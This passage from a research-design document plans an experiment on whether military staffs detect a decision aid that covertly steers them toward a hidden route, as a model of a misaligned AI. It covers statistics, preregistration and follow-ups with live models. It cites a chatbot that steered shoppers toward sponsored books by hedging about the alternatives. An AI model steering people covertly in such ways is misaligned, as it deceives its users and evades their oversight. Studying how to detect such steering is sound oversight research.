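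No result from ten staffs per arm could take this Bayes factor below 1/10, so the study can end after the first wave only if we find a difference. Showing that two rates are equal takes far more data. Even if exactly half of the staffs in each arm named the aim, the Bayes factor would reach six to one in favour of equal rates only at about 110 staffs per arm.

Early results can also mislead. In *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, Pawel and Held (2026) show a simulated study of a real effect in which the Bayes factor favours no effect after about 20 observations, then swings strongly towards an effect after about 50. They also note that stopping early can bias the estimated effect size and that checking the results partway through may reveal who had which treatment. For the brigade, a statistician outside the team should check the results and tell the researchers only whether to continue.

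A sensible rule sets a minimum and a maximum sample size in advance. One brain-imaging study, *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, planned to test at least 20 people per group and at most 60, and to stop in between if every Bayes factor of interest reached 6 in either direction.

### Separating detection from readiness to accuse

The analysis needs a multilevel model, which allows for differences between staffs as well as between officers. For the skewed and biased arms, it could be

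Pr(officer names the northern aim) = Φ(*a* + *bS* + *u*)

where *S* is 1 for the skewed aid and 0 for the biased aid, and *u* is the staff's own tendency to make the accusation. The function Φ turns a score into a probability, reversing the *z* used for *d′*. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, explains how to read such a model. The slope *b* is the sensitivity (*d′*), and readiness to accuse comes from the criterion:

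*c* = −(*a* + *b*/2)

A higher *c* means a stricter criterion. Without *u*, rates of 50% and 20% give *a* = −0.84 and *b* = 0.84, so *d′* is 0.84 and *c* is 0.42.

Separating sensitivity from the criterion matters most when studying warnings. In the earlier invented example, the warning left sensitivity at about 1.21 but lowered the criterion from 1.45 to 0.73.

Each officer uses only one aid, so the model for detecting the hidden aim can estimate sensitivity only for a whole group. The model for rejecting individual recommendations can estimate each staff's sensitivity, because every staff with an imperfect aid sees both good and bad advice. This second model should also let the 96 choices differ in difficulty. Otherwise, two obvious distortions could make the brigade's officers look better at spotting bad advice than they are. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) make the same point about lie detection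 in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, where a few transparent liars can have the same effect.

As a check, the researchers should calculate the share of officers on each staff who named the aim and compare these shares between the arms with a *t*-test. Hemming and Taljaard consider this simple method reliable when there are few groups. If its result differs from the multilevel model's, the finding probably depends on the model's assumptions.

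### How long staffs take to find the aim

One staff may identify the aim after four sessions with the skewed aid, and another after nine. The researchers need to compare these times, but some staffs will not have identified the aim when the campaign ends. Statisticians call these cases censored. Leaving them out would make detection look faster than it is, and counting them as permanent failures would ignore that some staffs had less time to identify the aim.

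The solution is to calculate, for each session, what share of the staffs that began it without an answer found one during it. Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) recommend this approach in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*. The following invented example has 20 staffs, with sessions counted from the start of the skew.

| Session with the skewed aid | Staffs yet to name the aim | Staffs that name it | Share | Estimated total so far |
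|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 55% |

Twelve of the 20 staffs had not named the aim by the end of their sixth session. Four of these started in session 7 of the campaign and had no sessions left, so the last row covers only the other eight. In total, ten of the 20 staffs (50%) named the aim, but the estimate is 55% because it allows for the staffs that ran out of time.

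The model should include the correction in session 9, since errors that persist after it are a strong clue. Staffs that don't fill in the weekly form should be analysed separately, because they have fewer chances to record a suspicion and so their detection times will tend to look later.

### Registering the plan

Before the first session, the researchers should register the main comparison, the rules for coding answers, the statistical models, the plan for handling absent officers and any rule for stopping early. They should also write down what they would conclude from each likely pattern of results. The registration has to stay private until the debriefing, because an officer who found it online would learn the study's hidden aim.

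Salvi and colleagues recorded in advance their prediction that a warning and "Sponsored" labels would make people less likely to choose the promoted books. The share choosing them fell only from 61% to 56%, which could be due to chance. Because the prediction was on record, they couldn't later claim to have expected this result.

### What different results would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
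|---|---|
| Officers reject bad advice equally often in the three imperfect arms but never name the aim | They catch errors without asking what the errors are for, so an aid could still steer them through choices where no single error is obvious |
| Officers name the aim much more often in the skewed arm than in the biased arm | They can tell a hidden aim from a defect, at least in this scenario |
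| Officers name it about equally often in both | They notice the lean and guess at the motive |
| Warned officers accuse every aid more often | The warning has made them readier to accuse, and only a rise in *d′* would show that it helped them to detect |
| Officers find the aim at *w* = 3/8, where an ideal observer needs about 12 choices, but not at 2/7, where it needs 29 | They can recognise strong steering but need much more evidence than the ideal observer |
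| Officers name the aim only after the correction in session 9 | A lean alone doesn't make them suspicious, but one that survives a repair does |
| Several officers name it alone, but their staffs' joint answers don't | Discussion is suppressing correct suspicions, so the remedy may lie in how staffs handle dissent |
| Staffs follow fewer northern recommendations, but nobody reports a suspicion | Officers are resisting the aid without understanding it, and may stop resisting if it changes its methods |
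| Nobody names the aim, and the blind analysts didn't either | The aim is too hard to find, so the result says little about officers |

Researchers should be careful about concluding "equally often", because a small study can easily miss a difference that exists. With 20 staffs per arm and rates of 50% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −17 to 27 percentage points. That result wouldn't show that the rates are the same, and the researchers should say so instead of choosing the third row.

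### From a scripted aid to a real one

However many officers take part, even a clear result would apply directly to only one hidden aim, written by one red team. Officers may notice a favoured route but miss a favoured supplier. The first follow-up should therefore use several aims, each written by a different team, and treat them as a sample in the analysis.

The scripted aid may also be easier or harder to detect than a real misaligned system. In the shopping experiment, telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced both its influence and people's chances of noticing it. A study should therefore report steering and detection together, because an aid that nobody detects may have little effect. Conversations that ended in a sponsored choice tended to be ones in which the chatbot had hedged about the other books or described them flatly, so a red team that concentrates on making the northern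 route look attractive could miss the methods a language model would use.

To address this doubt, researchers could give staffs a live model with the same aim and cap on harm. They should use several models, as Salvi and colleagues did with five, to check that the result doesn't depend on one. A harder test would use a model trained to have a hidden aim, like those in the auditing experiments. The study would come closer to the real problem because the red team wouldn't have planned the model's distortions, but the researchers would lose the exact match between arms.

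Lower stakes are harder to deal with because no exercise can reproduce the consequences of sending a real convoy into danger. Real stakes might make officers check more carefully, or leave them too busy to check at all. Researchers can't plant a skewed aid in an operation, but they could measure how long headquarters take to notice ordinary defects in software already in service, such as a map error. They could then compare this with how long the experiment's staffs took to notice the defect in the skewed aid. Similar times would make the experimental results more believable. If headquarters took twice as long, the experiment would probably overstate how quickly they would notice a skewed aid.

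Participants may also expect tricks, especially after signing a form that says the researchers may mislead them. The honest arm shows how often this expectation leads to false accusations, but not how much it adds to vigilance in the skewed arm. A separate exercise could use only honest aids and a consent form with no warning about deception. If 1% of officers accuse the aid there and 6% do so in the main study's honest arm, something about the main study is making officers suspicious, and the consent form would be the first thing to suspect. The main study's detection rates would then overestimate how often a headquarters with no reason to expect deception would notice a skewed aid.

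Twelve weekly sessions also can't show what happens after a year of daily use. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could either strengthen a system's influence or make people more sceptical. Researchers could help to settle this by studying a unit that already uses an aid every day and logging, with its members' consent, how often they check the advice. If checking keeps falling after the third month, a 12-week study will have observed officers while they were still relatively alert.
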